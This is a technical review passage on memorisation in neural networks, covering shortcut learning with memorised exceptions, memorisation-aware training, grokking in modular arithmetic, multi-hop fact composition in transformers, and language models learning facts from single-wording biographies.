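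These results are consistent with Feldman and Zhang's because the two studies measured different things. A typical image has a low memorisation score because a classifier would label it correctly without training on it. A diffusion model is very unlikely to reproduce a typical image exactly unless it trained on that image, but it has learned the common parts from many other examples, so it has less to store about that image. The training strings were all different, so removing duplicates would not have prevented the copying.

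## A shortcut combined with memorised exceptions

Memorising a rare photograph can help a network recognise similar ones, but it can also keep it from learning a better feature. This can happen when an easy feature gives the right answer for most training examples and the network memorises the exceptions. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, using artificial data modelled on a familiar problem. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a network can usually tell the animals apart by the ground they stand on.

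### Training with and without example-specific detail

Each artificial example has three parts. The core feature stands for the animal and always matches the label. The background matches the label in 90% of the training examples and is five times as strong as the core feature, which makes it easier to learn. The exceptions are cows on sand and camels on grass. The third part is example-specific detail, a list of random numbers unrelated to the animal or the background, like the pebbles in one photograph. In the test data, each animal appears equally often on grass and sand.

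During training, each example pushes each weight towards the right answer by an amount proportional to

(1 − p) × (size of the input that the weight multiplies)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. An example that the model gets badly wrong therefore pushes hard, and one that it gets right with confidence hardly pushes at all.

Suppose there are 100 training animals, ten of them exceptions, and p starts at 0.5 for all of them. Every animal pushes the core weight in the same direction, for a total of 100 × 0.5 × 1 = 50. The 90 ordinary animals push the background weight up and the ten exceptions push it down, so the net push is (90 − 10) × 0.5 × 5 = 200. The background input is also five times as large, so after one step it affects a prediction 20 times as much as the core input does. Soon the model assigns high probability to the correct label for the ordinary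 animals and to the wrong label for the exceptions.

From then on, the exceptions have the most influence on the weights. They raise the core weight and lower the background weight, but if the background weight falls too far, the model becomes less confident about the ordinary animals, and training on those raises it again. If the model can't use details specific to individual examples, it can get both kinds of animal right only if the core feature counts for more than the background. Training continues until it does, and the model then classifies new animals correctly on either background.

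When examples contain their own random detail, training on each exception also adjusts the weights for that exception's random numbers. Those numbers hardly overlap with any other example's, so the other examples do little to reverse the adjustment. The model becomes confident about the exceptions by memorising them, and the loss approaches zero while the model still relies more on the background than on the animal. Each example then produces only small weight updates, so the model changes little. In Bayat and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with such detail fitted all its training data but failed on unseen exceptions, while the model trained without it classified them perfectly.

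### What an ordinary test misses

The table compares two classifiers that both get every training example right. One relies on the background and has memorised the examples where the background gives the wrong answer, and the other relies on the animal.

| Animals in the test | Follows the background | Uses the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The training animals | 100% | 100% |
| New animals, 90% on the usual background | 90% | 100% |
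| New animals, backgrounds evenly mixed | 50% | 100% |
| New animals, all on the unusual background | 0% | 100% |

The background classifier scores 90% on an ordinary held-out test, which could look like a fairly good result on a hard task. Bayat and colleagues mention a real case in which networks for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down.

To expose such failures, researchers sort the test examples into groups by label and background, measure the accuracy in each group, and report the lowest:

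worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of P(right answer | example belongs to g)

Here the four groups are cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The background classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 0% however rare the exceptions are, because the measure doesn't depend on group size. But to use this measure, someone has to know which property to check and then label the test data for it.

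### When memorising takes less weight

A calculation by hand shows what determines which of the two solutions is learned. We give each of the same 100 animals a score, a weighted sum of its inputs that is positive when it favours the right answer. Of all the sets of weights that score every training animal at least 1, we use the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is the solution that long training with very little weight decay leads towards. We also assume that no animal's detail overlaps with another's. The table gives the results for strong detail (squared length 100) and weak detail (squared length 10).

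| Part of the score | Strong detail | Weak detail |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the animal | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Contribution of the background, for or against | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Total for a new animal on the usual background | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Total for a new animal on the unusual background | −0.28 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of memorised detail to a training exception | 1.28 | 0.39 |

With strong detail, small weights are enough to raise each exception from −0.28 to 1, so the model relies mainly on the background and gets new exceptions wrong. With weak detail, memorising the exceptions would take large weights, and using the animal takes smaller ones. Both solutions use the background, the animal and the detail to some extent, and the outcome depends on the relative sizes of their contributions.

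The number of exceptions matters as much as the strength of the detail. When the detail is strong but 100 of 1,000 animals are exceptions, the animal and the background contribute as much as they do in the column for weak detail. The model has to memorise each exception separately, but it has to learn the core feature only once.

### The theorem and its limits

Bayat and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of their inputs. The number of training examples n grows without limit, weight decay shrinks towards zero more slowly than 1/√n, and the background matches the label in more than 50.1% of the training examples. Under these conditions, the theorem states that the model gets all the training examples right. If there is no example-specific detail, it also gets new examples right, because it relies only on the core feature.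 If there is detail, its answer for a new example follows the background with a probability that approaches 1, provided that

d ≫ log n and γ ≫ σ·√(d/m)

where d is the number of random details per example, σ is their strength, γ is the strength of the background and m is the number of ordinary training examples. The condition on d keeps the details of different examples from overlapping much, and the condition on γ ensures that the model learns the background fastest.

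These conditions leave out the number of exceptions, but the hand calculation shows that it matters. A linear model can use d random numbers to correct at most about 2d exceptions. If exceptions make up a fixed share of a growing training set, d has to grow in proportion to n, which is a much stronger requirement than d ≫ log n. The proof also assumes that the core feature and the background contain no noise. Deep networks learn their own features, so a theorem about linear models can only suggest what they will do.

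### Larger networks and the cost of memorising

The idea that networks combine a shortcut with memorised exceptions is older. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used it to explain why larger networks sometimes did worse on rare groups. They worked with two image datasets that have since become standard tests.

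Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of its 4,795 training images, only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land, according to *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026). CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, including 162,770 for training. The task is to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among the women than among the men, so blond men are the rarest group.

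Sagawa and colleagues gave the rare groups extra weight during training so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, their smallest network got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6% in testing. Large networks made no training errors and had a lower average test error, but their worst-group test error was above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best large model had a worst-group error of 42.4%, compared with 26.6% for a much smaller one.

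Their explanation is that a large network tends towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. A small network cannot memorise the rare groups, so when these carry extra weight in training, it has to learn a feature that works for them. A large network can use the shortcut and memorise the examples it gets wrong.

In one of their simulations, the shortcut failed for 10% of the 3,000 training examples. The core feature was much noisier than the shortcut, and even the best use of it would misclassify about 16% of the examples. A model that used the core feature would have to memorise about 480 examples, while one that used the shortcut would have to memorise only 300, and large models used the shortcut. When the groups were equal in size, the shortcut failed for 1,500 examples, and larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones.

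If this account is right, removing examples from the larger groups should help. Sagawa and colleagues removed images at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data. The two networks had about the same average error. Giving rare examples extra weight doesn't help a large network in this way, because once the network can fit every example, the weighting no longer changes the solution that long training approaches.

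Later work disputes that size itself is harmful. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the size of several kinds of image and language model under ordinary training, without extra weight for rare groups. Larger models never did worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who had also found that ordinary training gave poor worst-group results at every size. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that larger pretrained models often had better worst-group accuracy with suitable class balancing. Among models that fitted all their training data, the gain reached 12 percentage points. A large network can memorise the exceptions, but good pretraining may already have given it features that make memorising them unnecessary.

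### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues propose a training method that uses memorisation as a warning sign. If one network has memorised an example, a network that did not train on it should get it wrong. The method therefore begins by training two networks, each on a random half of the data, and using each to predict the labels of the other half, so that every training example has a held-out prediction. It deliberately strengthens both networks' reliance on shortcuts during this training.

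The next step corrects the held-out predictions for how often they are right. If the two networks follow the background, and the background matches the label 90% of the time, a cow on grass gets a corrected probability of 0.9 for "cow" and a cow on sand gets 0.1. The main network then trains on the loss

ℓ( softmax( f(x) + log q(x) ), y )

where f(x) is the list of its outputs, one per class, q(x) is the list of corrected probabilities, and softmax turns the sum into probabilities. The main network has to supply only what the shortcut leaves out. In use, it predicts from f(x) alone.

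In the example with 100 animals, this removes the initial net push on the background weight. When f(x) is still zero, an ordinary animal has p = 0.9 and pushes with a strength of 0.1, while an exception has p = 0.1 and pushes with a strength of 0.9. The 90 ordinary animals push the background weight up with a total strength of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the ten exceptions push it down with 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the two cancel. Both groups push the core weight in the same direction, with a total strength of 18.

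Bayat and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "not" are the misleading clue. In CivilComments, the model must recognise toxic comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. All the methods used group labels on a separate validation set to choose the best version of the model. Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, also used group labels for training.

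| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 64.3 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Logit correction | 90.5 | 88.1 | not given | 70.3 |
| Memorisation-aware training | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Group DRO | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

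Just Train Twice and automatic feature reweighting give extra weight to examples that an earlier model predicted badly. Logit correction adjusts a network's outputs using a second, deliberately biased network. The new method beat ordinary training on all four datasets, by up to 43 points on CelebA. Two competing methods did better on Waterbirds, and several of the other margins are small compared with the variation between runs. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.4% on Waterbirds and by about three points on CelebA and MultiNLI, but rose slightly on CivilComments.

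Much of the gain may come from the two networks that supply the held-out predictions. An earlier method, XRM, uses the same networks to infer the groups and then applies group DRO. With no group labels, even for validation, XRM and memorisation-aware training both scored 88.1% on Waterbirds. Memorisation-aware training was less than one point ahead on CelebA and MultiNLI, and four points behind on CivilComments.

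The figures for ordinary training also vary. On CelebA, ordinary training scored 54.3% without group labels, higher than its score with them. On Waterbirds, Kumar's ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%, while Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, reached 81.2% by giving the two classes equal weight. Measured against 81.2%, the new method's gain would be seven points instead of 15.5.

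Bayat and colleagues argue that adjusting the outputs is more robust than weighting some examples more heavily. In a small test with a linear model, heavier weighting changed the path of training but not its end point, whereas adjusting the outputs changed both. But that adjustment grew with the model's weights, while the one in memorisation-aware training stays fixed. Memorisation-aware training still relies on stopping at the right moment.

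### Is memorisation the cause?

Several findings fit this account. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks often got every training example in the rare groups right but did badly on new examples from those groups. Bayat and colleagues estimated Feldman's memorisation scores for the Waterbirds images and found that they were higher for birds on the unusual background, and that memorisation-aware training lowered them. The scores are weaker evidence than they may seem, because any network that does well on the rare groups in training and badly in testing will have high memorisation scores for those groups, whatever caused the failure.

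*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for the memorised exceptions inside a network trained on Waterbirds. Switching off up to three influential channels changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points in the rare groups, but by no more than about two points in the common ones. Test accuracy in the rare groups stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these channels served mainly to memorise training images.

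The researchers then trained networks to give similar internal responses with and without such channels. Worst-group accuracy rose by 9 to 24 points across two kinds of network and both image collections, but the method also puts more emphasis on difficult examples, so the gain may not come entirely from reducing memorisation. Memorisation can also explain only part of the failure in the network they examined, which correctly classified 47.8% of the landbirds on water in training and 35.7% in testing. Memorisation may account for the 12-point gap, but the network misclassified most of these images even in training.

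Kumar tried to detect memorised exceptions by blurring the training images and checking whether a fully trained network changed its answer. The answer changed for about 70% of the images in the two rare groups, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% in the common ones. Kumar used these changes to rebalance the training data without group labels, and worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% achieved with true group labels. The experiment used one dataset and one training run.

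Kumar's explanation is that memorised answers are fragile. But blurring removes the fine detail of the bird and leaves the colours of the background, so a network that had properly learned to recognise the bird, and used the background only as a second clue, would also change its answer. The test is useful for finding exceptions, but it can't establish that the network had memorised them.

Networks can also fail this way without memorisation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network that receives new examples at every step, so storing old ones would not help it. The correct label depends on whether two inputs are equal, but a third input, the shortcut, usually predicts the label too. If the exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on them tends to zero,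 even when there is enough data to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent. This happens because learning slows once the network is confident about the ordinary examples, and there are too few exceptions to keep it going. In preliminary tests where exceptions made up a constant share of the data, the network eventually began to learn the rule, although it did not forget the shortcut. The cows and camels example is closer to this second case, since 10% of its examples are exceptions.

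Preventing memorisation may therefore not be enough, and some ways of limiting it can make a network rely more on the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measured this reliance by replacing the main object in an example with an unrelated one, such as a boat with a truck, and checking whether a model's output still followed the original label. A linear model with plenty of data and no weight penalty did not rely on the background. Adding a penalty introduced some reliance, because it favours features that can change the output with small weights. Reliance was still increasing with the penalty at the strength that gave the best results on ordinary test data. By contrast, Sagawa and colleagues had found that a stronger penalty improved worst-group accuracy in large networks trained with extra weight on rare groups. The penalty's effect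 seems to depend on whether the model could otherwise have memorised the exceptions.

The most direct remedy is still to change the mix of examples. Fazla and Hashemi trained one network to pick up the background and another to learn what the first had missed, then used the two networks' losses to choose 10% of the Waterbirds images without group labels. Ordinary training on these 480 or so images gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for the full set and 62.2% for a random tenth. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. A balanced tenth chosen using group labels gave a similar worst-group accuracy of 92.7%. As in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, most of the discarded images had only reinforced the shortcut.

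### When the same detail is harmless

A network can learn the right feature despite example-specific detail. Bayat and colleagues also trained models to fit a curve through points whose target values contained small random errors. The data contained no shortcut, and they varied only the strength of the example-specific detail. With weak detail, the model learned the curve and used the detail to fit the errors, so its predictions for new points were good. With detail ten times as strong, it learned the curve only partly and memorised the rest. With no detail, it could fit the errors only by bending the curve itself, so its predictions for new points were poor. Removing the detail does help the classifier of cows and camels, whose labels are all correct.

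## Networks that memorise first and learn the rule later

When some labels in a training set are random, image classifiers usually learn the shared pattern first and memorise the randomly labelled examples later. On small mathematical tasks, the order is often reversed. In this pattern, which researchers call grokking, a network fits its training examples quickly, fails on other examples for a long time, and then learns to answer those correctly too, although its training data have not changed.

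The usual example is addition modulo a prime such as 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by the prime. For 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers to add. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4.

### The original finding

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as addition or division and tested them on the rest. In their most dramatic example, networks trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 reached almost perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. Loss on the unseen half rose for much of that time, which would normally be a reason to stop training.

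The delay between memorising and generalising depended on how much of the table was in the training set. With a large share, accuracy on training and test questions rose together. As the share shrank, the delay grew steeply. In a task on combining permutations of five objects, when the training set held around 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Weight decay helped more than any other measure tested, and with it the networks needed less than half as many examples as with most of the others. The networks never learned some operations within the training budget. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even 95% of the table was not enough.

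### The rule inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one such network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113, and it generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

The method resembles adding on a clock with 113 hours. Turn the hand by 100 hours and then by 50, and it passes the top and stops at 37, which is the remainder of 150. The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far the hand turns per hour. It combines the angles of the two inputs with a standard identity,

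cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

On a single clock, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, which is too small a difference for a confident choice. The network used five clocks, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6, because an answer that is nearly right on one clock is far off on another.

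To check that the network relied on these waves, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. Removing any of the five frequencies increased the loss substantially, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

They could then track the rule's development during training by measuring the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and the training loss with those five removed. Until epoch 1,400, the network only memorised. The rule then grew steadily stronger until epoch 9,400, but the test loss stayed flat because the memorised solution still interfered. Over the next 4,600 epochs, weight decay removed what the network had memorised, and the test loss suddenly fell and accuracy jumped, well after the network had begun to learn the rule.

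Not every network adds in this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms. But periodic features are common. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in a diffusion model that grokked addition of numbers presented as images.

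Networks can also reuse the clock for multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer turns multiplication into addition by reordering the numbers. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Counting from zero, 2 is in position 2 and 4 is in position 4. The positions add up to 6, which wraps around to position 0, where the number is 1, so 2 × 4 gives 1.

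The reordering may explain why, in the earlier paper *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), starting from a transformer trained on addition helped with multiplication, but reusing only its representations of the number symbols did not. Both tasks require a network to add angles, but each needs the numbers in a different order around the circle.

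### Competing solutions

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an explanation for why a network would replace memorisation with a general rule when memorisation already fits all its training data. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which takes larger weights. Weight decay penalises larger weights, so training gradually shifts the network towards whichever solution gives more confidence for the same weight. Memorisation comes first because the network learns it faster, and the rule replaces it later if the rule needs less weight to reach the same confidence.

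Which solution needs less weight depends on the size of the training set. Each additional example is one more thing to store, so a network that memorises needs more and more weight to stay equally confident, while a network that uses the rule does not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size D* at which

weight needed to memorise D* examples = weight needed for the rule

Memorising takes less weight than the rule to reach a given confidence only when the training set is below a certain size. Varma and colleagues tested memorisation and the rule separately. The weight needed for a given confidence rose with the size of the training set in networks that could only memorise because their labels were random, and stayed level in networks that relied almost entirely on the clock method.

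The theory also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had already learned, which the researchers call ungrokking. They took networks that had learned addition from the full table and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. The remaining examples were consistent with the rule, but there were too few of them to make the rule more efficient than memorising the answers.

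The threshold dataset size was the same at every strength of weight decay tested, because the penalty applies to both solutions. Stronger weight decay only makes the change happen sooner. Weight decay also did not affect the dataset size at which the toy network switched from stored points to general features.

Near the critical size, a network can end up with a mixture of memorisation and the rule. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six finished with partial success on unseen sums, including one that reached 83%.

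The biggest gap in the theory is that grokking also occurs without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their example of division modulo 97, although Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with some form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues suggest that, even without weight decay, training tends slightly towards solutions with small weights. They do not explain why networks take longer to learn the rule than to memorise the examples.

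### How long the wait lasts

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured what determines the waiting time. The study covered 384 combinations of settings for networks with two hidden layers, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps. Across these, the number of steps needed to reach 95% test accuracy was roughly proportional to

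H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width of the network, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. The table gives the effect of doubling each one, and of going from the lowest value tested to the highest.

| Setting | Values tested | Speed-up from doubling | Speed-up over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the table | 30% to 97% | 4.1 times | 11 times |
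| Weight decay | 0.1 to 3 | 1.6 times | 9 times |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | 1.4 times | 5.5 times |
| Width | 128 to 512 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |

Doubling the data had the largest effect, and Kataria concludes that data matter far more than network size. But weight decay had nearly as much influence over the range tested. It also affected whether networks generalised at all. Nearly all did so with a weight decay of 1 or more, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1.

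The formula is unlikely to hold for small training sets. It predicts that going from 30% of the table to 29% would lengthen the wait by about 7%, but Power and colleagues found increases of 40% to 50% for a step of that size. They used a different task and transformers, but one would also expect a steeper rise near a critical dataset size, below which the network never generalises. The formula leaves out the runs that failed to generalise, explains 73% of the variation in the rest, and is based mostly on one run per combination.

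A single run can be misleading about when, or whether, a network will generalise. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained five networks on 20% of the sums modulo 97, changing only the random seed. All five had memorised the training set by step 2,000. Four generalised, after 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000 steps, and the fifth still had not generalised when training stopped at 400,000.

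Manir and Rupa also found that both too much and too little weight decay prevent grokking. Networks with four hidden layers failed to grok in all five runs, which they attribute to depth. But in another experiment, wider four-layer networks with weaker weight decay and a higher learning rate grokked in all five runs, so depth alone can't be the reason.

### How large a network must be

A network can grok, or memorise its training set before learning the rule, only if it is large enough to memorise that set. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that models well above the estimated minimum size can still learn the rule straight away. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the division table. From experiments with random labels, they estimated that these models store about 0.785 bits per parameter (an adjustable number, such as a weight). The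 training set for division modulo 113 has 6,328 examples, and each answer contains about 6.8 bits of information, so a model should need about 55,000 parameters to memorise it.

Their explanation is that memorising and generalising are in a race, and a model groks only if it memorises faster. They measured the time to memorise on random labels and the time to generalise on real division, and fitted both for primes p from 97 to 139:

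epochs to memorise ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5·f)

epochs to generalise ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

P is the number of parameters, and f is the share of the model's capacity that the training set would fill. For division modulo 113, the formulas give roughly these values:

| Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 880 | 170 | learns the rule at once |
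| 240,000 | 100 | 100 | about equal |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 21 | memorises first |

Across ten primes, the size at which the two measured times were equal closely tracked the size at which models began to grok in every run, although the second size was typically about a third smaller.

A larger prime means a larger table and more to memorise. The formulas predict that above a prime of about 168, no size of model would memorise first in every run. This was roughly right, although a few sizes still did so at 173, 181 and 191. None of the sizes tested did at 193, 197 or 199. So with enough data, these models can learn the rule without a long memorised stage, whatever their size.

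These results also limit Kataria's conclusion about size. Doubling a transformer's width roughly quadruples its parameters, which by Song and Ye's formula makes it generalise about 4.7 times faster, compared with 1.2 times in Kataria's simpler networks.

### Facts that work in only one role

In modular arithmetic, every test question uses symbols that appear in many training sums. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test, in which a network had to apply a rule to facts it had never used with that rule. The rule was to combine two facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the year Barack's wife was born.

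The training data included 40,000 artificial facts as single statements, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. It also included two-step questions that used only 95% of these facts. The other 5%, called isolated facts here, appeared only as single statements.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it could answer at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about facts that training had combined. After about 50 times as many steps, it could answer almost all of them. Even after two million steps, it had not learned to combine two facts that had appeared only in isolation during training.

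The competing-solutions account fits the part that succeeded. A network that memorised everything would have to store 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-step answers, whereas one that used the rule would need at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Grokking came sooner when training included more two-step questions per fact. Adding entities while keeping that ratio fixed made no difference, so Wang and colleagues argue that the mix of the data matters more than a critical dataset size.

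The need for two copies also explains the failure. The network has eight layers, which process a question in order. The lower layers look up Barack's wife and produce an internal representation of Michelle. The upper layers use it to look up her year of birth. They can't use the weights of the lower layers, so they need their own copy of the fact about Michelle. Training creates that copy only for facts that serve as the second step of some two-step question. An isolated fact is stored only in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the network has found Michelle.

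Networks can use isolated facts when a task needs both facts at the same time. Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare two entities, for example by age. The lower layers looked up both ages in parallel and the upper layers compared them, and this worked for isolated facts too.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested each role separately. They also trained a looped network, which passes the signal through the same four layers twice, so that both steps use the same stored facts.

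| Fact in the first step | Fact in the second step | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined in training | Combined in training | perfect | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined in training | improves late in training | 97% |
| Combined in training | Isolated | near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | near chance | 84% |

The ordinary network had lasting difficulty only with the second step. Zhang and colleagues also explain why training on single facts does not help the upper layers. When the question is when Michelle was born, the lower layers have already found the answer, and the upper layers only have to pass it on. The researchers tested this by training only the upper layers on single facts, presented as internal representations instead of symbols. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the network had been failing, although this training included no two-step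 questions.

The looped design also helped with real facts from Wikidata, written in ordinary language. Two such networks correctly answered 74% and 79% of questions with an isolated fact in the second step, and 62% and 66% when both facts were isolated.

An ordinary network can manage without the loop if facts appear in the right role in the training data. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) added a copy of each single fact with a meaningless placeholder, which moved the fact to the position that a second step occupies in a two-step question. The network then learned to combine isolated facts perfectly. This worked only when the facts that training had combined also appeared in the new form, perhaps because they link it to the two-step questions. The test used a small world of 200 entities, and the method requires knowing in advance which role a fact will need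 to play.

### Teaching new facts to a network that has the rule

In all these experiments, the isolated facts were in the training data from the beginning. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked what happens when a network is trained on new facts after it has learned the rule. They used a transformer with shared layers that could combine isolated facts after about a million training steps. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old facts and the two-step questions about the old facts.

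The network could use a new fact in the first step almost immediately. It failed when the second step needed a new fact, even though its middle layers contained the right linking entity (Michelle, in the example). It could answer such questions only with either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts.

Shared layers solved this problem for facts present from the start of training, but the study does not establish why they don't solve it for facts added later. One possible reason is that the network's internal representation of an entity never exactly matches the one produced by the entity's input symbol. In the looped network that Zhang and colleagues studied, these two representations of the linking entity had a similarity of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same direction. Long training might attach a fact to both representations, while brief fine-tuning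 might attach it mainly to the one produced by the symbol.

He and colleagues also gave one network extra two-step questions that used isolated facts only in the second step. Its accuracy on unseen combinations rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but its middle layers did not contain the linking entity. After fine-tuning, it could recite new facts but not combine them with old ones. High accuracy on unseen questions about familiar facts is therefore weak evidence that a network can apply the rule to new facts.

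Another network, trained with extra questions that used isolated facts in both roles, learned to combine facts through the linking entity within 300,000 steps. It handled new facts as well as the network trained for a million steps, so the longer training had made up for missing examples but had not produced a more general skill.

### Outside small algorithmic tasks

Researchers can produce grokking on ordinary data, but mostly by deliberately creating the conditions for it. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, text and molecules. According to Varma and colleagues, the networks started with unusually large weights, so they memorised quickly but generalised only after the weights had slowly shrunk. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and other simple statistical models. They could also induce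 it on algorithmic data by adding inputs with irrelevant information, perhaps for the same reason that random detail helped the classifier of cows and camels to memorise its exceptions.

A language model has no single moment in pretraining when it has fitted its data, because it is trained on most texts only once or a few times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found no point at which performance on most test questions jumped together. It did find smaller delays when groups of training texts were paired with related test questions. Scores on the questions rose only after the loss on the texts had levelled off.

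Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for a similar delay in how models learn grammar. They trained small language models (35 to 130 million parameters) and tested at intervals whether the models gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an almost identical incorrect one. They divided the test pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five of the six grammatical patterns that met their criteria, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier on phrases that had appeared than on phrases that had not. The delay was longer than random divisions of the same pairs would usually produce.

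This would be expected if models learn particular phrases first and the grammar behind them only later. But phrases that occur word for word in a training text probably also contain more common words than unseen phrases do. The random divisions do not control for this, so part of the delay may be due to the unseen phrases being harder.

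## Facts that a language model reads in only one wording

A language model can work out a grammatical rule from many sentences, but it can't work out where a particular person was born from a rule, so it has to store that fact. If its training text describes the person in only one wording, the model often can't use the fact to answer questions, even if it can recite the text perfectly.

### One biography or five

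Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a main subject, an employer and a city of work. A program wrote one biography per person, with one sentence for each fact, always in that order. It chose each sentence from about 50 templates, so the wording varied from person to person, but the model saw each person's facts in only one wording. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton. She studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

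The researchers trained a language model with 124 million weights only on these biographies, going through them about 540 times. When reading a biography, the model could then predict the start of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. Next, they fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" It learned these answers almost perfectly. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the same kinds of question about the other half, whose biographies it had also memorised.

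Even that figure makes the model look better than it is. The model got 33% of the birth dates right, probably because they always came straight after the name, and this adds 5.5 points to the average over six facts. Always answering "New York" for the city of work would add another 2.3 points, because 13.7% of the employers have their headquarters there.

More training and a larger model did not solve the problem. A model with 682 million weights, trained on the biographies for 1,350 passes, still failed on the other half with every fine-tuning setting the researchers tried. Changing the biographies helped, as the table shows.

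| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in random order | 4.4% |
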